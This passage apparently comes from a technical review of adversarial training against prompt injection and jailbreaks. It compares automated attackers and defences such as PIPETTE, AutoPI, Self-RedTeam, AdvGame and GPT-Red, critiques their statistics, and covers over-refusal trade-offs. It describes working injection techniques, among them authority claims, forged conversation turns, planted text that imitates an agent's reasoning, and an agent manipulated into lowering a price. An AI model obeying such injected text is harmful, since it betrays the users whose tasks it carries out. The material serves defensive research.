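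Attackers that search without reinforcement learning can show the same mode collapse. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, labelled the techniques in successful prompt injections against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. Over 99% of the successful injections from Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, included a claim of authority. For AutoDojo, which has a language model revise its attacks without training, five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of successes. *AUTOPI* also reports that OpenAI's attacker GPT-Red collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

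### Rewards for different wording

Developers of attacker models have tried to prevent mode collapse. PISmith, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, gets a bonus for choosing tokens less predictably. The bonus shrinks once the average success rate passes a threshold, so the pressure to explore weakens once the attacker has found something that works. The developers of RL-Hammer, a similar attacker, tried rewarding candidates for sharing few words with each other, or for being far apart in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings are close together. According to *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues, RL-Hammer earned these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences and adding irrelevant text at the start, while still using the same trick.

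In an earlier experiment, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers without a reasoning check. The training set combined hand-written attacks with RL-Hammer's, which were concentrated on two templates. The average attack success rate fell across five families of static attacks, but for one family it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis cite only the rise as evidence that narrow data harms a defence. The rise is about 1.6 standard errors over 420 test cases, so it could be due to chance. The average fall is also weaker evidence than it seems, because RL-Hammer's two templates are among the five test families.

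### PISmith's attacks against RL-Hammer's

*PIPETTE* (He et al., November 2026) tested whether the attacker that breaks more tasks also supplies better training data. It ran PISmith and RL-Hammer against the undefended Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks and kept every attack that worked. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and supplied 7,132 attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282, although its larger batches gave it twice as many tries.

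They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning, with the two-part reward for finishing the user's task and ignoring the attacker's. They tested both models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using three attacks absent from training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation. The other two, TAP and a genetic search that creates new attacks from earlier ones, revised their attacks for up to about 250 attempts per task. The most successful of the three succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%) against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, and on 11 (27.5%) against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

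If the two results were independent samples, the difference would have a 95% interval of roughly

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times0.725}{40}}$$

or −1 to 41 percentage points. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a paired test would be more appropriate, but the paper gives only totals. If every task broken on the RL-Hammer version was also broken on the PISmith version, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two sets of broken tasks did not overlap at all, it would arise about 20% of the time. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs.

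The choice of the 40 tasks adds more uncertainty. From each of AgentDojo's four groups, He and colleagues picked ten tasks that static attacks had already broken on the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates would probably be lower over all tasks. Within each group, the team took eligible tasks in numerical order. As a result, all ten Slack tasks share one attacker goal, and seven of the ten travel tasks share another. Because of this overlap, the 40 tasks provide less information than 40 independent ones would.

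The team repeated the comparison using supervised fine-tuning and using a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack broke.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
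| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups. If the two collections were equally good, RL-Hammer would still do better in at least three of four independent comparisons about 31% of the time. Without the first row, the totals are 24 and 22 out of 120. The Llama rows are also weak evidence about the effect of quantity, because the collections were close in size there, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

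Some of the gap in the first row may come from how often the defended models finish tasks, since an agent that gives up more often also carries out fewer of the attacker's commands. Without any attack, the Qwen3-4B trained on RL-Hammer's data completed 53 of 97 tasks, the one trained on PISmith's completed 59, and the undefended model completed 60.

The study is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's data are worse. It better supports the more modest conclusion that a large collection of attacks with a high success rate does not guarantee a good defence. PISmith supplied two thirds more attacks for Qwen3-4B without any clear benefit.

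### PIPETTE's remedy

PIPETTE rewards the attacker for techniques it has not used before. It works from the explanations of how each attack diverts the agent, which also serve to remove duplicates. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and the vectors form the columns of a matrix $X$. PIPETTE then looks for 32 components from which it can approximately rebuild them all:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|X-D\Gamma\|_F^2+\alpha\|\Gamma\|_{1,1} \qquad \text{with } \|d_k\|_2\le 1$$

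The columns $d_k$ of $D$ are the components, and $\Gamma$ records how much of each component goes into each explanation. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the vectors. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalizes the sum of the absolute values in $\Gamma$, so that each explanation uses only a few components. The resulting sparse dictionary of attack components includes a false signal that the user's task is complete and another component that presents the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list. A single attack can combine the two.

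When the attacker writes something new, PIPETTE finds the components that best rebuild its explanation. Another language model grades, from 1 to 5, how completely they account for the way the attack works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this grade is the explainability score $E$, and the attacker earns an extra reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \Phi_{\text{adv}}\,(1-E)$$

where $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, and one that it cannot explain at all earns 1. Failed attacks earn nothing extra, so the attacker gains nothing by writing strange but useless text. PIPETTE compares this reward within each group separately from the reward for success. If all six candidates in a group work, the success reward can't distinguish between them, but the coverage reward still favours the unusual ones.

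Every 25 training steps, PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary, keeping the old explanations and adding those of successful attacks that scored below 0.5. The attacker therefore stops earning the bonus for a new trick soon after finding it, and doesn't earn it by returning to an old one.

He and colleagues also used dictionaries to look for mode collapse in the other two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes up to successive points in its training, and measured how well these explained ChatInject's attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two dictionaries, while PIPETTE's attacker later reached about 0.60. This supports the idea that RL-Hammer and PISmith kept producing similar attacks. But the comparison uses only one family of unseen attacks, and nobody has checked the grader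 against human judgments. PIPETTE's attacker also trained on rewards from the same kind of score.

The second half of PIPETTE trains the defender. It teaches the agent to check, before each action, whether the last tool output contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves the user's task. It also gives feedback on individual tokens through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own predictions made with extra information. After the agent has acted, the same model scores each token $y$ twice, once with a note $z^+$ telling it to ignore the planted text and once with a note $z^-$ telling it to obey:

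$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid H',z^+)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid H',z^-)}$$

Here $H'$ is everything the agent has read and written before that token, including the attack. Suppose a token that begins a bank transfer has probability 0.02 with the first note and 0.60 with the second. Its score is −3.4. A token that opens the user's next email, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, scores 1.6. Training subtracts the average score, limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the feedback for the whole attempt. With an average of zero, the two tokens get −0.20 and 0.16. This lets an agent that resists the attack but stops halfway still learn which of its tokens were useful. Scoring with both notes is meant to cancel effects that any such note would have, such as making the model end its reasoning early.

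### Results, and the missing comparison

The full method lowered the average success rate of five unseen static attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.5% on Qwen3-4B and from 13.5% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B's completion rate on attack-free tasks rose from 61.9% to 65.0%.

The next table gives results for the adaptive attacks on the same 40 tasks, and the share of attack-free tasks completed. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also fine-tune the model. GPT-OSS-20B is an OpenAI model that already had instruction-hierarchy training.

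| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Clean tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 15% | 30% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 50% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5% | 10% | 49.5% |

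The defensive training reduced the share of users' tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed while under attack, from 97.5% to 90% in the genetic search. The searches used a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to write the attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

These results come from new data and a new training method together. To separate the two, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on the same PIPETTE attacks with three versions of the method. Reinforcement learning with only the two-part reward cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the reasoning checks lowered it to 2.4%, and adding the token-level feedback lowered it to 1.4%. Most of the resistance to this attack therefore doesn't depend on PIPETTE's new training method. The additions did more for usefulness. The share of users' tasks completed under attack rose from 45.5% with the basic reward to 58.1% with both additions,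 and the share completed without an attack rose from 59.8% to 65.0%.

The team also used PIPETTE's attacks with the two standard training methods. In the four setups of the earlier table, the most successful attack broke 8, 1, 4 and 2 of the 40 tasks after this training, fewer than after training on either of the other collections. But PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama. Its attacker worked on 12 tasks at each step, compared with four for the others, so it worked on each task about three times as often. More techniques, more attacks and wider practice across tasks could each explain the better defence. A run without the coverage reward, cut to the same number of attacks, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

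The earlier paper by He and colleagues comes closer. They trained RL-Hammer with and without a similar reward for unexplained techniques, then trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the fifth. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the final gap is only five points, and the first defender from the run without the reward did as well as the last one from the run with it.

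Another experiment in that paper changed the training data, then the training method. Genetic search broke 50% of 40 tasks on a model trained by reinforcement learning on six hand-written kinds of attack. Training instead on attacks from the attacker with the diversity reward lowered this to 17.5%, and adding reasoning checks and separate rewards for security and usefulness lowered it to 7.5%. The change in data made more difference than the change in method, but the generated attacks differed from the hand-written ones in strength as well as variety, so variety may not explain the whole drop.

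*PIPETTE* relies on two studies of jailbreaks, by Lee and colleagues (2025) and Dabas and colleagues (2026), for the general claim that the variety of attacks matters as well as their number. The second study includes a control that *PIPETTE* lacks, a training set of fixed size. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, covering more attack skills under that control improved robustness to unseen jailbreaks.

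### Measuring coverage

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, uses PIPETTE to argue that when a vendor says it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many were the same attack. Answering that requires a way of counting techniques that different developers can share.

Quality-diversity search is designed to find many kinds of attack. It divides possible attacks into cells and looks for a good attack in each. In Rainbow Teaming, a jailbreak method from 2024, each cell combines a category of harm with a style of attack. A new attack is compared only with the one already in its cell, so a very effective style cannot displace the others. The developer has to choose the cells in advance, and the search doesn't reward differences that the cells don't capture.

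AutoPI, published in November 2026, applies a similar idea to prompt injection. Its cells come from PIAtlas, a taxonomy of how attackers construct injections, with six classes divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. AutoPI adds one more, for a technique that had none, which makes 132. For each task, AutoPI tries one ready-made attack and then has a language model write an attack for every sub-technique. It reworks each failure up to three times, using another model's diagnosis of what went wrong, for a maximum of $1 + 132\times4 = 529$ attempts. By default it stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis define technique coverage as

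$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of listed techniques with at least one successful attack}}{\text{number of listed techniques}}$$

The table compares attackers on AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. PIMiner collects a library of strategies before it attacks. The success rates are from runs with equal compute, while the coverage figures are from longer runs in which the other attackers had extra attempts.

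| Attacker | Tasks broken | Techniques covered, of 34 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one ready-made attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker that breaks the most tasks does not reliably show how many techniques work, and an evaluation with few techniques can miss the weakest point. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use forged conversation turns. The general attacker could also have forged turns, but evidently did not make full use of that technique.

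AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it writes its attacks from the same list used to score them. To test how much this mattered, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successes without seeing which attacker wrote them, and compared equal samples of 98 successes. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner then narrowed to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. An embedding-based measure that doesn't use the list put the two about level with one embedding model and PIMiner ahead with another. On tasks that the ready-made attack could not break, AutoPI led on all these measures. AutoPI's attacks are therefore more varied on the harder tasks, but 31 against 22 overstates the general difference.

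Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their results do not show whether higher coverage produces a more robust model.

### Techniques nobody has found

A coverage score depends on a list of known techniques. AutoPI uses 31 of the 34 techniques now listed, or 91%. If researchers later add 16 techniques that AutoPI has never used, its coverage falls to 62% even though its attacks haven't changed. *SoK* (2026), the paper that introduces PIAtlas, describes the space of attacks as unbounded but structured. It derives the six classes from current understanding of how an injection can subvert a model, and predicts that later work will revise even the classes. The taxonomy can show which known techniques a test left out, but it doesn't estimate how many techniques exist.

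Labelling can also hide new techniques, because the model that labels AutoPI's attacks chooses from the existing list and may give a new technique the nearest familiar name or no label. PIPETTE's dictionary handles this better, because a working attack that its entries don't explain gets a low score and can be added to the next version. But the dictionary still contains only techniques that the attacker has already found.

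The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen type as roughly the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If 500 successful attacks include 10 techniques that each appear once, the next success has about a 2% chance of showing a new one. This assumes that the same attacker keeps drawing attacks in the same way, and another attacker may search differently. In its full sweep, AutoPI succeeded with six techniques that none of its three rivals got to work. The rivals succeeded with three that AutoPI had missed, even though those three were on its list of techniques to try.

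## What happens when attacker and defender are trained together?

An attacker that trains against a fixed model gains little from searching further once one technique works. In self-play, the defender trains too, and when it learns to resist that technique, the attacker has to find another to keep earning rewards. Developers hope, partly because of a theorem, that this process will keep producing new attacks and that a defender that withstands them will also resist attackers it did not train against.

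### The equilibrium argument

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat self-play as a game between two players. The attacker $\pi_A$ sends a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ replies with $y_D$, and a judge model gives the exchange a score $r$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe reply that also helps the user scores more than 0. The defender tries to raise the average score, $V$, and the attacker tries to lower it:

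$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A,\pi_D), \qquad V(\pi_A,\pi_D) = \text{average of } r(y_A,y_D) \text{ over their exchanges}$$

The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The formula resembles the min-max objective for image classifiers, but the adversary here is a model that learns from every contest rather than a search that starts over on each image.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium $(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)$ the defender answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends. The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $y^0$. An attacker that sent only $y^0$ would bring the average score $V$ down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it would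 gain by switching:

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\;\le\; V(\text{always send } y^0,\;\pi_D^*) = -1$$

But a defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender would therefore gain by switching to refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

### Why a real run can miss the equilibrium

As Liu and colleagues point out, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one. Learning can fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose the attacker picks a number $a$, the defender picks a number $d$, and the score is $a \times d$. The equilibrium is at $a = d = 0$. If the players start at $a = 1$ and $d = 0$, and at every step each moves its number in its own favour by 0.1 times the slope of the score, the pair of numbers circles the equilibrium and drifts outwards. After 100 steps, its distance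 from the equilibrium has grown from 1 to about 1.64.

The proof also assumes the attacker can switch to any prompt. A real attacker is a language model with limited training, and it may never find $y^0$. "Safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe, so anything the judge wrongly scores as safe still satisfies the guarantee.

Another gap is that the argument treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, while language models usually sample their replies. With sampled replies, it shows only that the average score on each prompt is not negative. A defender that gave an unsafe answer half the time and a safe answer with the top score of 1 the other half would average 0 and meet that condition.

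In practice, Liu and colleagues add rewards that are not zero-sum, for correct formatting and for keeping a request's original meaning. They argue that these rewards act as limits on the players' strategies, and that the theorem still holds approximately if the penalties for breaking the limits are large enough. As evidence that their penalties were large enough, they note that the defender's share of harmless answers settled near 100% in training. But that share was measured against the attacker it trained with. X-Teaming, an attack program that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 62% to 80% of 50 requests against the three Qwen models they trained. A defender can therefore respond harmlessly to its training attacker almost every time and still be far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

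### Self-RedTeam

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. Each round starts from a short request, and half of these requests are harmful and half harmless. The program sends some requests straight to the defender and gives the others to the attacker to rewrite. The attacker tries to disguise the harmful ones and make the harmless ones look alarming. In both roles, the model reasons privately before it writes.

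A judge model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender's reward combines a term $h$ for harmlessness with a term $f$ for refusing at the right times.

| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refuses | $h + f$ |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | $h - f$ |
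| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | $-h - f$ |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | $h + f$ |
| Harmless | Refuses | $h - f$ |

The attacker's reward is the defender's reward with the opposite sign. The attacker can therefore win by drawing out a harmful answer or by making the defender refuse a harmless request, so the defender is discouraged from over-refusing. The defender's reward favours a flat refusal over a reply that offers safe information on a related subject.

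The attacker and defender share one set of parameters but produce opposite training signals, so the program standardises the rewards for each role separately. Liu and colleagues found this step critical. The final version also trains on ordinary conversations, with answers from the original model, to preserve general ability. A run takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 14 benchmarks (11 fixed sets of prompts and three attack programs). On the four models that already had safety training, the nine measures of how a model handles harmful requests improved by an average of 33% to 45%. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 95%, matches a fall from 6.3% to 0.3% for Llama3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, which rarely worked to begin with. On a harder test, disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the success rate fell from 67.5% to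 21.4% for Llama3.1-8B and from 74.2% to 37.2% for Qwen2.5-14B. On the Qwen model, the success rate of PAIR, a program that rewords requests, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 76% to 66%, a difference of five requests out of 50.

The next table compares versions of the method on Qwen2.5-14B. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. The harmless requests come from WildJailbreak. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers in ordinary chat to those of a stronger model.

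| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |
| Defender only, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
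| Self-play, with ordinary conversations (Self-RedTeam) | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play clearly beats training the defender alone when neither method trains on ordinary conversations. Adding these conversations restores the model's chat ability but removes much of self-play's advantage. Self-play still does better on WildJailbreak, by 4.5 to 13 percentage points across the four safety-trained models, but the training requests also came from WildJailbreak. On DAN, it does slightly worse than defender-only training on all four models.

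The value of private reasoning depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B did about as well without it, but Llama3.1-8B refused far more harmless requests, answering 52.8% of them compared with 85.2% when it had private reasoning.

It is less clear how much a learning attacker contributes. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only version as training on static attacks, but the training prompts they list are undisguised requests. If that version never saw a disguised request, comparing it with joint training shows the value of training on disguised requests, and a fixed attacker could have written those too.

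The evidence on variety is more direct. Liu and colleagues trained another attacker against a fixed defender and had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender wrapped the request in a detailed story 86.3% of the time. In self-play, the commonest tactic made up 29.8% of attacks. The paper turns such shares $p_i$ into an effective number of tactics:

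$$2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

On a measure of variety where four equally used tactics would score 4, the self-play attacker scored 4.6 and the attacker trained against a fixed defender scored 1.9. Variety more than doubled with self-play but remained small compared with the 35 tactics on the list, since three tactics still accounted for 82% of the self-play attacks.

### The case for separate models

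One drawback of sharing parameters is that safety training can affect the attacker as well as the defender. Liu and colleagues found that the Llama3.1-8B attacker refused to write an attack in 25% of sampled cases, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) also object to sharing because a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to release as a defender.

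They also object to the zero-sum reward. If the attacker gains whenever the defender's reply is bad, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models and rewards the attacker when the defender answers a harmful request helpfully or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing. The defender should deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject, which Self-RedTeam's reward discourages.

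Paulus and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of their game, the defender's best answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker only affects which prompts the defender practises on. The variety of its attacks matters because a real model has limited training and learns most about the prompts it sees.

AdvGame has two other distinctive features. Its judge compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models are poor at scoring single answers consistently. The training prompts and answers come from versions of the attacker and defender that use running averages of their recent parameters, which stops each model from overreacting to the other's latest change. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

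| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no running averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

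In the fourth row, the attacker still rewrites requests but doesn't learn to win, a comparison that Self-RedTeam lacks. Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and lowered it by about five points on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Co-training therefore helped here, but two details of how it was done, the pairwise judge and the running averages, made much larger differences on all three benchmarks.

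AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam also held against two adaptive attacks that reword requests. PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of requests against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam, while TAP succeeded on 10.0% and 40.3%. The lead disappeared against GCG, which produces odd-looking text and succeeded on 25.3% of requests against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had aimed to defend only against attacks in natural language.

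The comparison is unequal in other ways too. AdvGame runs could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, or 768 processor-hours, while a Self-RedTeam run needs at most about 16. The two papers also used different judges. Liu and colleagues report that Self-RedTeam cut DAN's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 22.2%, while Paulus and colleagues found no change. AdvGame also reduced the share of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that Llama3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%, about the same loss that Paulus and colleagues measured for Self-RedTeam.

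### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI applied self-play on a much larger scale in July 2026. GPT-Red is an attacker that started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 product. Its main purpose is to write prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a training loop that the email assistant can illustrate:

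1. The program picks a task with its conversation and files, such as summarising unread email, and picks one defender from a group of models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, here the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret to an outside address.
3. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender. After each trial it sees what the defender did, often with the probability of each token, and it can revise the draft or write code to test many variants. The defender doesn't train on these trials.
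4. The attacker submits a final version. Programs and language models check that it stays within the rules, for example by keeping to the expected format and length. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program puts a valid attack into the email, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the summary.
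7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity check matters because an attacker with too much freedom would win in ways that no outsider could. The attacker may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but not things such as how the defender's search tool works. The two rewards in step 6 are usually not exact opposites. If the defender ignores the attack but never finishes the summary, neither player gets a reward. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, though the reward gives the defender a reason to keep working.

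OpenAI made most of the training tasks by converting ordinary tasks from its existing training data, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. The tasks used to train any new skill can therefore also supply new settings for attacks.

In a smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues on the IH-Challenge tasks, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a technique, dropped as the defender learned to resist it, and rose again with the next one. Early attacks included crude attempts to override earlier instructions. Later, the attacker learned to plant text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender carries on as if it had already decided to obey. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker was improving overall rather than cycling through the same techniques.

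Wallace and colleagues then compared three ways of supplying attacks to a defender. The first used a fixed attacker that only followed written instructions, the second let that attacker try its drafts on the defender, and the third used self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat. However, most of the paper's test sets for such attacks come from OpenAI's own trained attackers, so they may favour a defender that practised against the same kind of opponent.

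### One attacker, many defenders

Training against an opponent that also learns doesn't by itself keep an attacker's methods varied. OpenAI's preliminary runs with a single defender led to mode collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem at Microsoft with separate attacker and defender models that took turns training. Their attackers worked well against models they hadn't trained against, but the attacks tended to become less varied during co-training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed more varied with a single opponent. The three systems differ in too many ways to tell which difference was responsible.

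OpenAI's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, which can reward it for learning more than one trick. Suppose trick A works in 60% of attempts on the first defender and 10% on the second, while trick B works in 10% on the first and 60% on the second. An attacker that faces each defender half the time and uses only trick A succeeds in 35% of attempts. One that can use both tricks, and tests the defender before choosing, succeeds in 60%. If A worked in 60% of attempts on both defenders, learning B would not raise the attacker's success rate. The defenders therefore need different weaknesses, and Wallace and colleagues say that models resistant to different kinds of attack were especially useful.

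To look for this effect, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested each successful attack on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker was adapting to its target. This is weaker evidence that it used many techniques, because one technique with details fitted to each defender could also fail to transfer. Comparing the number of techniques it used when trained against one defender and against nine would have tested the claim more directly.

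Wallace and colleagues also trained only the attacker. It became better against the defender it trained on, worse against others, and more prone to mode collapse. They report this without publishing the data, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender.

GPT-Red also did well outside its training tasks. On scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

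### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

GPT-Red's training reversed adversary rotation by having one attacker, GPT-Red, face many defenders, which was meant to vary its attacks. OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, the model it planned to release. GPT-5.6 could benefit from the many defenders only through the variety of these attacks, so adding defenders did not expose it to any technique that GPT-Red never discovered.

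For one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on an earlier model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and the whole domain of programming agents. The table shows the results of these and several other tests.

| Test | Who wrote the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
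| Stronger half of the attacks, held-out datasets, held-out programming domain | GPT-Red | Resisted more than 50% in each test, and 89% in the best |
| Planted text that imitates the model's reasoning | An OpenAI attacker specialised in this technique | Resisted 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Copy of the public competition, with fresh attacks | GPT-Red | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Original attacks from the public competition | People | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |

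The tests in the first row are the most informative about generality because they vary the attack strength, the dataset or the whole domain while GPT-5.6 stays the same. They also show the most remaining weakness. In the worst one, GPT-5.6 may have failed almost half of the cases, though Wallace and colleagues note that grading errors and ambiguous tasks keep any model from reaching 100%.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 was trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from strong automated attackers, and GPT-5.6 is several versions newer. OpenAI had also used attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. To measure GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would need to compare two versions of GPT-5.6, one trained with GPT-Red's attacks and one without. The test also covers a technique that GPT-Red uses heavily, so GPT-5.6's training probably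 included it.

The competition test is more demanding because GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. The test left out the safeguards around the model in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would face more obstacles. But the success rate is per attempt. If attempts were independent, a 4% rate would give an attacker a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which gave the defender an advantage. Training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, as Guo and colleagues did with their IH-Challenge model, would show how much of GPT-5.6's resistance remains when the attacker has adapted to it.

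The human attacks avoid the problem of using one attacker for both training and testing, but they are static. The contestants wrote them for earlier models, and the Gemini results showed how much replaying old attacks can overstate a new model's robustness.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, using its own attacker and its choice of scenarios and graders. Tests by outsiders with their own adaptive attacks would avoid this dependence. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no rate, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.6 became more likely to abandon legitimate tasks that contain suspicious text. They also acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, on attacks spread over several turns and on jailbreaks. The high figures for GPT-5.6 are therefore mainly evidence about prompt injections in text, and much weaker evidence about the multi-turn attacks that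 still worked on most requests against Self-RedTeam's Qwen models.

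## Does it help to order attacks from weak to strong?

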